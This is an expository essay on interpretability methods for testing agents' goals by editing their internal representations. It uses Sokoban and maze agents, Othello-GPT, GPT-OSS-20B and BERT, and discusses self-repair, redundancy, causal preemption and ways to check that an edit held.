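Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from step to step. The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, with 32 activations for each square of the 8 × 8 board.

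Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the cell state at each square. The probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Together, these predictions form a plan of the agent's future moves, whereas a world state describes the present board. Editing the plan therefore tests whether the agent follows it, but doesn't directly test the agent's goals.

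Probes decoded the agent's plan much better from the cell state than from the raw board, and almost equally well at each of the three layers, so the plan can be read from all three at once. The plan also kept improving when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, so the network revises its plan as it runs.

To see whether the plan controls behavior, they designed levels with a short route and a longer one. In some levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. Unedited, the agent took the short route. The edit had two parts:

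- on the squares of the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" at every step;
- at the start of the long route, they added the direction that led into it, until the agent or the box had passed that square.

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers edited one layer at a time, in 200 levels of each kind, and compared the results with those from random vectors of similar size.

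| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Editing one layer usually worked, even though the other two also held the original plan. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, one-layer edits were often weak. Repeating the edit at every step probably helped in the agent. The agent's layers also feed into one another repeatedly, so an edit in one has many chances to spread to the others. This second explanation is based on the network's design, and the experiment does not test it.

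The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. The agent had only two routes, so almost any disturbance on the short one may send it down the other. The results for walking varied greatly from one random vector to the next. The 200 levels of each kind are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

Leaving out the "never" part of the edit lowered the success rate, especially for walking. Writing the start of a new plan was often not enough while the old one remained in place. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent chooses where to walk largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies less on this when planning how to push boxes.

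The best layer to edit also depended on what the researchers were editing. In another 200 levels, the unedited agent always failed, because it pushed a box onto the nearest target and blocked the only corridor to another box. At layer 2, editing the agent's planned direction so that it would step into the corridor often made it solve the level, but editing the first box's planned direction so that the agent would push it aside worked no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. A researcher who had tried only the box edit at layer 2 would have seen no more effect than from random vectors, even though the agent's plans do guide its behavior.

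### Harder levels and weaker effects

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested an agent of the same design in standard levels from the hardest set. They used a more exact edit. If h is the activations, p is the probe's direction for the desired answer and α is the score it should reach, then

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) · p / ‖p‖²

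The edit adds just enough to raise the desired answer's score to α, or nothing if the score is already higher. It also sets the other answers' scores to zero.

In about 24,000 tests, editing a box's planned direction changed where the box went 49.3% of the time. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the walking levels that Bush and colleagues designed.

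Bush and colleagues offered the agent a complete alternative route and edited the plan throughout the level. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tried to change individual moves in difficult puzzles, where most changes are mistakes. They also concluded that the agent gives its box plan priority over its walking plan. In an ordinary level, the next push largely determines where the agent has to stand, so an unedited box plan could override an edited walking plan even though the two plans hold different information. In the walking levels, both routes led to the same boxes, so the box plan didn't determine which route the agent took.

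Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, so the researchers tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any worked. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, so the increase alone does not show that the edits failed because the agent was avoiding such positions. If that is why they failed, the agent rejected those edits because they would have ruined its chances of solving the puzzle, which is evidence about its goal.

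### When the editing stops

Taufeeque and colleagues report the most direct evidence of an agent abandoning an edited plan. In a nearly empty level, they edited the planned direction of a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed the longer path they had imposed. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter path. They say this usually happens when they stop imposing a worse plan.

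Another level had two equally good routes. Without edits, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Editing its walking plan at only the first step made it take the right-hand route and stay on it. An edit toward the left-hand route also worked.

The second result shows that an edit to a recurrent agent can persist. The agent seems to have kept the edited plan when no better plan was available and dropped it when one was. The comparison is only suggestive, because each case is a single level and the edits changed different parts of the plan. Still, it makes it harder to argue that the network simply restores whatever it had stored before an edit.

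When the agent departed at the fifth step, it may have been returning to its original plan, or it may have worked out a new one from the board. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it could also have rebuilt a plan from activations they had not edited. They edited only the square where the box or the agent currently was, so the activations for other squares still held information that contradicted the edit.

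Later work on how the network plans makes this kind of rebuilding plausible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that particular channels of the network's memory each represent one direction, and a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box from there in that direction. The network's convolutions extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and put negative values at obstacles. Editing one square of a path leaves the boxes, the targets and the rest of the path in place, so the same process could presumably restore the old path.

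Bush and colleagues' agent also revised its plan when the real board changed. In five example levels, the researchers added a wall that blocked a box's planned route, and the agent planned a way around it within a few steps. In five others, they removed a wall and opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three of these and kept its old plan in two.

In the two levels where the agent kept the old plan from memory, the picture of the board showed a better route. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some plans as complete and stops looking for improvements. The old route still worked, so the agent had less reason to revise it than when a wall blocked the way. In other cases, new observations override the plan in memory.

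### Two ways back to the original state

These experiments changed plans or real boards. The same two influences, observation and memory, could also undo an edit to a world state such as the key's location. Suppose the maze agent reaches the fork on its third step along a corridor. The key is on the left, and the agent uses a working record of the key's location to choose which way to turn. At step 1, a researcher changes that record from "left" to "right".

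If the key stays in view, the network recomputes its location from the new picture at step 2. The working record returns to "left", and the agent turns left at step 3. The edit is undone without any component responding to it, because the environment serves as an unedited copy of the key's location.

Now suppose a wall hides the key after step 1, so the agent has to remember the key's location. Its memory contains a second record, the store, which the network copies into the working record at the start of each step. The researcher has edited only the working record, so at step 2 the network overwrites the edit with "left" from the store, and the agent again turns left at step 3.

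The table adds three variations. It assumes that the agent pursues the key, and that a picture showing the key updates both records.

| Key after step 1 | What the researcher edits | Working record at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | Agent turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view | Working record, once | right | left | left | left |
| In view | Working record and store, once | right | left | left | left |
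| Hidden | Working record, once | right | left | left | left |
| Hidden | Working record and store, once | right | right | right | right |
| In view or hidden | Working record, at every step | right | right | right | right |

Editing the store as well as the working record helps only when the agent cannot see the key. Memory then preserves the edit, much as the Sokoban agent kept to an edited route when both routes were equally good. Editing the working record at every step works whether or not the key is visible, but stopping one step before the fork gives the same result as editing only once.

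Real agents may combine what they see with what they remember. If the network took 70% of the record's value from memory and 30% from the picture at each step, an edit would fade from step to step as it faded from layer to layer in the earlier example. The agent would turn right at a fork one step after the edit but left at a fork two steps after it.

How much of this applies to the agents in these studies depends on each agent's design. The cheese agent has no memory, so an edit at one step can affect the next only through the move the agent makes. Mini and colleagues applied their edits every time the network ran, so the edited state could not revert between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also trained a Sokoban agent without memory. A probe could read its plan about as well as the recurrent agent's, but the plan did not improve from step to step because the network computed it afresh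 each time.

The recurrent Sokoban agent could undo an edit using either its board input or activations that the edit left unchanged. The network feeds its encoding of the board into each of its three layers on each of three passes, so the true board enters nine times between moves. Each layer also carries forward its cell state and its output, and the last layer's output returns to the first layer on the next pass. Bush and colleagues edited only the cell state. If a layer had already computed its output when they made the edit, that output could have carried the original plan into the next pass.

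With this wiring, either route could undo an edit, but the wiring doesn't show that either did. Researchers measured the agent's departure from the imposed path at the fifth step and its new plans after a wall appeared, but not the source of the new path. To identify it, they could stop editing and show the agent a board on which the imposed path is the best one. If the agent still left that path, memory would be the more likely cause.

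After an edit, a network may also recover the original world state more easily than the original plan. A picture of a Sokoban board shows where the boxes are but not what the agent plans to do with them, so the network has to search for a plan again and may settle on the edited one. In the maze, the key's location is visible in the picture itself. While the key is in view, an edit to its location should therefore fade faster than an edit to the agent's route. The Sokoban edits described here changed only plans, so they may make edits to an agent's world model look more durable than they are.

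## What an absent behavioral effect says about goals

Suppose the maze agent keeps walking left after researchers edit its record of the key's location. Concluding from this that the agent does not pursue the key assumes that the edited record governed its decision.

An agent's actions depend on both what it believes and what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both, so many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behavior. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on predicting an agent in new environments from its past behavior alone, even if a world model is assumed to guide it. Researchers can try to fix the belief with an edit so that only the goal is unknown, but if the edit may not have held, they are still unsure of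 both.

### Explanations for a null result

At least five things could have happened when the maze agent walks left after an edit from "left" to "right":

- **Never written.** The edit changed what a probe reads but not the activations that the network uses, as in the two-part network that Li and colleagues imagine.
- **Overridden.** The edit wrote the new location, but unedited copies or later components kept the original one in control.
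- **Irrelevant to the goal.** The edit held, but the agent turns left out of habit or is after something else.
- **Same action either way.** The edit held and the agent pursues the key, but the left corridor is the best route to both locations.
- **Unable to act.** The edit held and the agent pursues the key, but it cannot work out or carry out the new route, perhaps because too few layers remain after the edit.

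Of these explanations, only irrelevance supports the conclusion that the agent does not pursue the key. More than one explanation can be true at once, since an edit may fail in an agent that did not pursue the key anyway.

A real example of a misleading null result comes from a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available.

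For their editing test, they built pairs of grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. No move was best in both grids of a pair, and they kept only pairs where the model chose a best move in each. They then ran the model on one grid and inserted activations from the other.

Changing the positions of the agent and the goal in the prompt changed the model's move in every pair. Inserting activations at a single layer never did in 456 runs, which covered three layers and four sets of token positions, including all the tokens that describe the grid. Inserting activations at all layers at once did change the move when the edit covered the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Someone with only the single-layer results might have wrongly concluded that the positions of the agent and the goal played no part in the model's choice.

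In 144 control runs, the correct move was the same in both grids, and the edits never changed the agent's move. An agent that pursues the goal should make that move in either grid, so a null result is the correct outcome.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers. But they did not track the edited state through later layers, so their results do not show whether anything reversed the single-layer edits. The all-layer edit replaces so much of one run with another that its success is unsurprising.

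The same model illustrates how an agent can be unable to act on a belief. In grids where fog hid distant squares, it walked into walls and returned to dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model the researchers also tested, headed for known dead ends too. If acting on an edit in such a grid required the agent to turn back and try another corridor, the edit might persist and still have no useful effect on the route.

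### How much to conclude from one null result

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the inference about the agent's goal depends on whether the edit survived until the decision. Suppose the researchers start with a probability of 0.5 that the goal tracks the key. If it does and the edit survives, the agent's behavior changes 90% of the time. If the edit doesn't survive or the agent doesn't pursue the key, behavior changes only 5% of the time, because of accidental disturbances.

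Let s be the probability that the edit survives. An agent that pursues the key gives a null result with probability

P(null | pursues key) = 0.10 · s + 0.95 · (1 − s)

An agent that does not pursue it gives one with probability 0.95. Because the two hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(pursues key | null) = P(null | pursues key) / [P(null | pursues key) + 0.95]

If the edit certainly survived, the probability that the agent pursues the key is 0.10 / 1.05, or about 0.10, so the null result is good evidence against the goal. If the edit survived with probability s = 0.3, a key-pursuing agent gives a null result with probability 0.03 + 0.665 = 0.695. The probability that the agent pursues the key is then 0.695 / 1.645, or about 0.42, so the researchers have learned very little.

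Repeating the experiment helps only if the edit has an independent chance of surviving each time. The table compares that case with one in which the method either always works on this network or never does.

| Probability that the edit survives | After one null result | After 20, if survival is independent each time | After 20, if the method always or never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
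| 0.9 | 0.16 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

In the bottom row, 20 null results either nearly rule out the goal or barely change the estimate reached after one. If the method always or never works, repetition can rule out only the possibility that the method works and the agent pursues the key. It cannot distinguish an agent that ignores the key from one whose network overrides every edit. As null results accumulate, the probability that the agent pursues the key falls toward (1 − s)/(2 − s) but never below it. That limit is below 0.05 only if the researchers were at least about 95% sure from the start that the method worked.

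The null results are also evidence that the method doesn't work. With s = 0.3, 20 failures reduce the probability that it works from 0.30 to about 0.18.

Assuming independence can be badly misleading, as the 456 runs on GPT-OSS-20B show. If each edit survived independently with probability s = 0.3, that many null results would put the probability that the model's moves track the goal below 10⁻⁶⁰. But the prompts had already shown that its moves depend on where the goal is. Most of the failures probably had the same causes, because the runs used the same model and a handful of editing sites.

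Real edits will often fall between the two assumptions. A head that copies the original location to later positions may do so in every maze, while other forms of repair vary between inputs. Researchers could reasonably give more weight to 20 null results from different layers and methods than to 20 from one layer, though all 20 edits may still miss the same copy.

Evidence from a change in behavior depends much less on how often edits survive than evidence from no change. With s = 0.3, one change in the predicted direction raises the probability that the agent pursues the key from 0.5 to 0.86, assuming a 5% rate of accidental changes. In most of the Sokoban tests, however, random vectors produced the intended route in about 30% of levels. At that rate, the same result would raise the probability only to 0.62.

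### Mistaking redundancy for preference

Researchers might hope to avoid the problem by comparing two objects. If the agent responds to edits of only one, the editing method has evidently worked at least once, so the difference appears to come from the agent's goals.

In some grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing. GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. To test whether the model pursues the key as well as the goal square, a researcher might be tempted to edit the recorded location of each and see which edit the model follows.

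But the comparison assumes that edits to either object's location are equally likely to survive. Suppose an agent values a key and a coin equally, and its network holds two copies of the key's location and five of the coin's. An edit that reaches two copies of each changes both of the key's copies but only two of the coin's five. In the averaging model used earlier for Othello, the agent would follow the key edit and ignore the coin edit. It would seem to prefer the key only because its network stores the coin's location more redundantly.

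With the probabilities from the previous example, the share of edits that change the agent's behavior is

response rate = 0.05 + 0.85 · g · s

Here g is the share of mazes in which the agent pursues the object, and s is again the probability that the edit survives. The response rate depends only on the product of g and s, so we can't determine either one from the response rate alone. For example, the rate is about 13% if the agent pursues the object in 90% of mazes and edits survive 10% of the time, and it is the same if those two percentages are swapped.

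*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) raises the same concern about interpretability research in general. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and methods that miss redundant causes would then miss those kinds more often. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If this were also true of how agents represent the world state, an agent could seem least interested in the object it pursues most. This is only a possibility, because the evidence from McGrath and colleagues comes from language models recalling facts.

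In the cheese maze, subtracting a cheese vector weakened the agent's pursuit of the cheese, but subtracting a corner vector did not weaken its pursuit of the corner. This could mean that the cheese mattered more to the agent, or that the corner vector was a poor match for what draws the agent to the corner.

### When an edit only partly holds

A partial override sometimes changes behavior, and the change can be harder to interpret than a null result. Suppose an edit cuts the lead of "left" over the other move from 3 logits to 0.1. An agent that samples its moves from these two scores would turn left about 52% of the time. It might look confused or indifferent to the key, although it would reliably pursue a key whose location it represented clearly.

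The agent might also appear to have a different goal. Suppose it values the key at 10 and a nearby coin at 6, and has time to reach only one. In a normal run it goes for the key. After the network partly overrides an edit to the key's location, it treats the key as equally likely to be on the left or the right. Walking to either side now has an expected value of 5, so the agent takes the coin. A researcher who assumed the edit had fully taken effect would conclude that the agent prefers the coin.

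This example assumes that the network treats a weakened record as an uncertain one, and an edited network might do something less sensible. Some indirect evidence suggests that agents can act on uncertain records. Arghal and colleagues decoded maps from GPT-OSS-20B in which the agent and the goal each appeared blurred over several squares. More of the model's moves counted as correct when they considered several likely positions instead of only the most likely one. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but part of the improvement is automatic, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

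When Baldwin edited a player's favored corner in Othello, the result was similarly ambiguous, with the moves nearest the new and old corners ranked highest. Someone who did not know the original preference might have inferred that the player favored both corners.

### Causes that have backups

Philosophers of causation have studied the same problem for decades. In David Lewis's 1973 account, one event causally depends on another if the first would have happened with the second and would not have happened without it. Mueller illustrates the problem with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so under this account its breaking does not depend on her throw, even though her throw broke it.

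Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the hydra effect as examples. A network's main record of the key is like Suzy, and a backup that takes over only when that record is missing is like Billy. If removing the record doesn't change the agent's turn, then the turn did not depend on the record in this narrow sense, but the record may still have played a part in the normal run.

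Surviving copies are more like two rocks that hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Mueller considers this case, called overdetermination, harder to detect than a backup. Researchers can expose a backup by removing a component they already know matters, but with overdetermination it is unclear where to start looking. In the averaging model with five copies, testing the copies one at a time and recording only the agent's turn would reveal no cause.

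Lewis tried to handle preemption by tracing a chain of dependence from cause to effect. Suzy's throw would count as a cause of the breaking if the breaking depended on some intermediate event that itself depended on her throw. But the last event in such a chain does not always depend on the first. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, yet he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

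Even if researchers show that an edit changes a record, and show separately that the record can affect the agent's turn, it does not follow that the edit affected the turn. Mueller notes that dependence does carry over when the first event can fully determine the intermediate event and every path to the outcome runs through that intermediate event. All of a transformer's activations at one layer, taken together, satisfy the condition on paths, but a single head or token position usually does not.

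Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which McGrath and colleagues suggest for assigning responsibility in networks with self-repair, allows a test for causation to hold some other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. In the maze, the equivalent test is to remove the main record while holding its backup at its normal, inactive value. If the agent then turns right, the record was a cause of its left turn.

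Replacing a signal may also avoid triggering a backup that would respond to its removal. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a diagram of neurons that seem to represent a general, a major and a private. Switching off the general's neuron has no effect on the private's, because the major's neuron then makes it fire. But a private who obeys the highest rank would act differently if the general gave a different order. Similarly, if a backup stays inactive whenever it receives any signal about the key, the agent might follow an edited signal, even though the backup would hide the effect of an ablation. There seems to be no direct test of this in a trained agent yet.

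### Effects that cancel

Researchers who infer causes from statistical data also need an assumption about hidden effects. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, call a probability distribution faithful to a causal graph if its only independences are those implied by the graph's structure. Faithfulness rules out cases in which one variable affects another along two paths whose effects cancel exactly.

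Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, discuss a well-known example. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a blood-clotting chemical, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were equal, they would cancel out, and thrombosis would be equally common among women who take the pill and women who do not. Zhang and Spirtes point out that without a further assumption such as faithfulness, researchers cannot infer from the independence of two variables whether one causes the other.

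*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) expresses the example in equations that also fit an edit. Let X be the size of the edit, Z the response of a later component and Y the change in the agent's preference for "left":

Z = αX and Y = βZ − γX

The edit lowers the preference directly by γX, and the later component raises it by αβX. If γ = αβ, the two effects cancel and Y is zero for an edit of any size.

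An edit is an intervention, and interventions usually give much better causal evidence than passive observation. But an intervention can still have no visible effect on something it directly influences, as Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) explain in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. In one of their examples, suppressing gene A would directly change gene C's activity, but gene B compensates and keeps C stable. They argue that such cancellation is likely in systems that engineers or evolution have made robust.

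They propose a weaker assumption, that an intervention must change at least its most immediate effects, those it can reach by a single path. The next component to read an edited residual stream receives the edit by a single path. Later components receive it both directly and through earlier ones, so its effects on them may cancel. The agent's turn comes after all these paths have combined, so the absence of an effect there is the weakest evidence that the edit did nothing.

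Mazaheri and colleagues cite work showing that near-cancellation, which limited data cannot distinguish from exact cancellation, is much more common. This weakens what they describe as a standard defense of faithfulness, that exact cancellation requires an unlikely coincidence. An agent's choice between two corridors needs even less of a coincidence to stay the same, because partial compensation can be enough to keep "left" ahead.

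Cancellation can also be part of how a system works. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems reliably violate faithfulness, because they hold a variable steady against outside influences. With a good thermostat, for example, the indoor temperature may barely vary with the weather, although the weather affects the house all day.

An agent that can see its surroundings may correct for the effect of an edit. Suppose a brief edit sends the maze agent one step to the right, but it then sees the key on the left, turns back and reaches it. A researcher who recorded only the agent's destination would report a null result and might conclude that the agent does not pursue the key. But the destination stayed the same because the agent corrected its course toward the key, so its full path is evidence that it does pursue the key.

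### Would a more sensitive measurement solve the problem?

Since repair is usually partial, a sensitive measurement should still show some effect of an overridden edit. McGrath and colleagues similarly point out that automated ablation studies retain some signal because compensation is typically incomplete. Mueller acknowledges that when several components support the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. As of 2024, no one had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model.

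This is a good reason to measure the agent's preference and not just its turn. In the probability example, suppose a more sensitive measurement detects the leftover effect of an overridden edit 60% of the time if the agent pursues the key, and still gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With s = 0.3, one null result would lower the probability that the agent pursues the key to about 0.25 instead of 0.42. If each maze provided an independent chance to detect the leftover effect, repetition would be useful again, and 20 null results would bring the probability below one in a million even if the network overrode every edit.

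The improvement disappears if no effect is left to measure. Unedited copies can almost completely restore an edited record over several layers, and in some models an ablation increased the right answer's lead.

Removing one copy of a redundant signal may also have very little effect when the component that reads it is near its maximum output. Suppose a component's output is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is −3 without the signal and each of two copies adds 6. With both copies present, the output is almost 1. Removing one lowers it by only about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.95. A researcher who tested one copy at a time would have to notice an effect about one twentieth as large as that of removing both.

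A sensitive measurement can detect a small effect from an edit, but the size of that effect does not by itself show how strongly the agent pursues the key. A small effect could come from a strong goal and an edit that the network mostly undid, or from a weak goal and an edit that lasted. The disturbance itself might also have caused it, as in the 11% of cases where the cheese agent's most likely action changed even though the inserted activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

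### Did the edit ever test the goal?

Another response is that an overridden edit never changed the agent's belief, so it did not test the goal hypothesis. If the original record still governs behavior, the agent effectively still believes the key is on the left, and an agent pursuing the key should walk left. In the probability example, once researchers know that the edit was overridden, a null result is equally likely whether or not the agent pursues the key, so the probability that it does stays at 0.5.

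This response is right about what an overridden edit shows, but researchers can't use it to determine whether a particular edit was overridden. It could also make the hypothesis that the agent pursues the key impossible to refute. If the only evidence that a belief changed is a change in behavior, someone could dismiss every null result as a failure to change the belief.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that different sets of beliefs may predict the same behavior, and that there may be no fact about which set a system really has. If an edit only partly overrides a key's original location, one part of the network may plan a route using the edited location while another chooses the next step using the original one. There may then be no single answer to where the agent believes the key is, although researchers can still ask which stored location controlled a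 particular decision.

Researchers can also decode an agent's beliefs, without editing them, and judge its actions against those beliefs. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from GPT-OSS-20B at each step and worked out the best move on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were correct on the decoded one. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate record of the grid.

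But across the five grid sizes, an average of 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the decoded map, compared with 86.9% on the real grid. Because the decoded map was a slightly worse guide to the model's behavior than the real grid, it cannot be a complete account of what the model believed. The same caution applies when a probe reads "right" after an edit. The reading is evidence about the agent's belief separate from the turn itself, but the agent may decide the turn using a different record from the one the probe reads.

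## Checking that an edit held, and making it hold

Researchers can use measurements other than the turn itself to check whether an edited location was still controlling the maze agent when it turned. If the original location has come back, they can make the edit stronger or wider, but a strong enough edit may make the agent turn right regardless of its goal.

### Reading the state back

The most direct check is to apply a probe after the edit and see where it places the key. This should be a different probe from the one that guided the edit, because pushing activations along a probe's direction until it reads "right" guarantees that reading, even if the rest of the network doesn't respond.

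In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained one set of probes for editing and another, on different sentences, for checking. They used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and edited whether it represented a sentence's subject, such as "boy" in "the boy with the keys", as singular or plural. The verb in each sentence had to agree with the subject.

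They scored each edit on completeness and selectivity. For a switch between two values, completeness is the probability the checking probe gives the new value. If an edit moves the key to the right and the probe then gives "right" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a probe's reading of something else, in this case whether a nearby noun like "keys" is singular or plural. The table compares three methods at BERT's last layer, each at the strength that best balanced the two scores.

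| Method | How it changes the activations | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves them to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the large gap in completeness comes from AlterRep replacing a value where INLP removes it. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The checking probes had therefore never been trained on an activation with the number removed, and their readings of one may mean little. A maze edit that erases the key's location would have the same problem if every training maze had a key.

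A probe at a later layer can reveal a reversal like the one at C4 in Othello-GPT. But the residual stream keeps whatever an edit adds unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 8 might read "right" from that addition alone, even if no component has used it. Readings at positions the researcher did not edit are better evidence, because the new location can reach them only through attention. In an agent with memory, readings at later time steps provide the same kind of evidence.

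Training the probes separately does not help if both rely on a copy of the information that the network does not use. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found that this could happen in BERT (*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, 2022). They split its activations into two halves and estimated how much information each held about a sentence's grammatical structure. In a version trained to answer questions, one half held 2.7 units, the other 2.8, and the two together only 2.8, so a probe could rely on either half while the network used the other.

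Training probes with a random part of the activation hidden each time pushes them to draw on every copy of the information. Earlier work had found no sign that a question-answering model used grammatical structure. Edits guided by the new probes changed the model's answers much more than edits guided by ordinary probes, so the earlier finding was probably wrong.

The edits still had almost no effect on two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their predicted probabilities never changed by more than about 1%. Tucker and colleagues suggested that these models may not use grammatical structure. However, they edited only the first sentence of each pair, and the activations for the second may already have held information about the original structure. Better probes help find copies of that information within the edited activations, but not copies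 at other positions.

If a separate probe reads "right" at many places just before the agent turns, the network has probably not restored the original location, but the edit may still have missed the record that controls the turn.

### Measuring every action's probability

Recording the probability of each action can reveal a partial override, in which the edit shifted the agent's preference without changing the action it takes. The measurement should cover all available actions. An edit might raise "right" from 3 logits below "left" to 1 above it, while "stay put" remains ahead of both. Comparing only "left" and "right" would then give the false impression that the agent changed course.

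Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap in a language model that they edited to be more truthful. Editing attention heads chosen with probes raised the scores of true answers on a fixed list slightly more than editing random heads did, but it was no better at making the model write true answers of its own. A true answer can become more likely than a listed false one while both remain too unlikely for the model to write.

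Disturbing the activations can itself cause a small shift in probability, whatever the edit was meant to change. Researchers can compare the shift with the effect of a random edit of the same size, and with the effect of inserting activations from another maze where the key is in the same place.

### A positive control

A positive control is another behavior that researchers already know depends on the edited state. Suppose the maze agent carries a camera and keeps it pointed at the key, even when the key is behind the agent. An edit that moves the key's recorded location from left to right should make the camera swing to the right. If the camera swings but the agent still walks left, the edit reached something the network uses, so it is much less likely that the edit was never written.

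But the camera and the turn may rely on different records of the key's location. Or the network might read the location at layer 5 for the camera and at layer 8 for the turn, with the original location returning in between. So a good control should depend on the state at about the same depth as the behavior being tested. If the camera does not move either, the edit probably failed, and the agent's turn is weak evidence about its goal.

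Tests of edited facts include something close to a positive control. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) changed a language model's weights so that it gave false answers, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden, and measured how far the new answer carried over to reworded prompts. An edit that works only for the original wording has changed the model's response to that prompt more than it has changed the fact. Rewording is a weaker control than testing a different behavior, because the reworded prompt still asks for the same answer.

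The chess experiments had a stronger one, in the moves that passed through the deleted pawn's square.

### Comparing an edit with a real change

Researchers can also move the real key to the right and measure how much that changes the agent's preference. The edit's effect can then be expressed as a fraction of the real one:

F = (lead after edit − original lead) / (lead after real move − original lead)

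Suppose "left" leads by 3 logits in the original maze and trails by 3 when the key is really on the right. If the edit lowers the lead to 1.5, F is (1.5 − 3) / (−3 − 3), or 0.25. The agent still goes left, but the edit had a quarter of the effect of actually moving the key.

If the agent turns right when a real key is on the right, it can carry out the new route, and the left corridor is not the best route to both key locations. The edit may still have been made too late for the remaining layers to work out a new route.

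An edit tests whether the agent's turn depends on one particular record. Moving the real key can show that the agent follows it, but the move also changes other things in the picture. The agent might be heading for the brightest object or the corridor with a shadow in it, rather than the key's location. Researchers may also use an edit to learn how an agent would act in a situation they cannot stage.

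For the same reason, a perfect edit to the location record may have an F below 1. F is also unstable when the real move has little effect, because the denominator is close to zero. An average F can mislead too, since 0.5 could mean half the effect in every maze or the full effect in half of them. An edit can also have a larger effect than the real change, as happened with the added connections in one of the maze-solving transformers.

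### Repeating the edit without building it up

If the representation of the original location reappears at a later layer, researchers can edit again there. Repeating the edit worked in Othello-GPT, but adding the same vector each time can move the activations far outside their normal range.

In the earlier toy model of a returning state, a copy is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and each layer moves it 30% of the way back toward +1. A push of −2 flips it from +1 to −1. The table compares repeating that push with clamping, which resets the copy to −1 each time.

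| Edit number | Copy after another push of −2 | Copy after clamping | Push that clamping needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −3.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −4.1 | −1 | −0.6 |

After four pushes, the copy is about four times as far from zero as it would be with a real key on the right. Clamping keeps it at the natural value. The size of the corrections also shows how strongly the network pulls the record back at each layer. The Sokoban edit that added only enough to reach a chosen score worked similarly.

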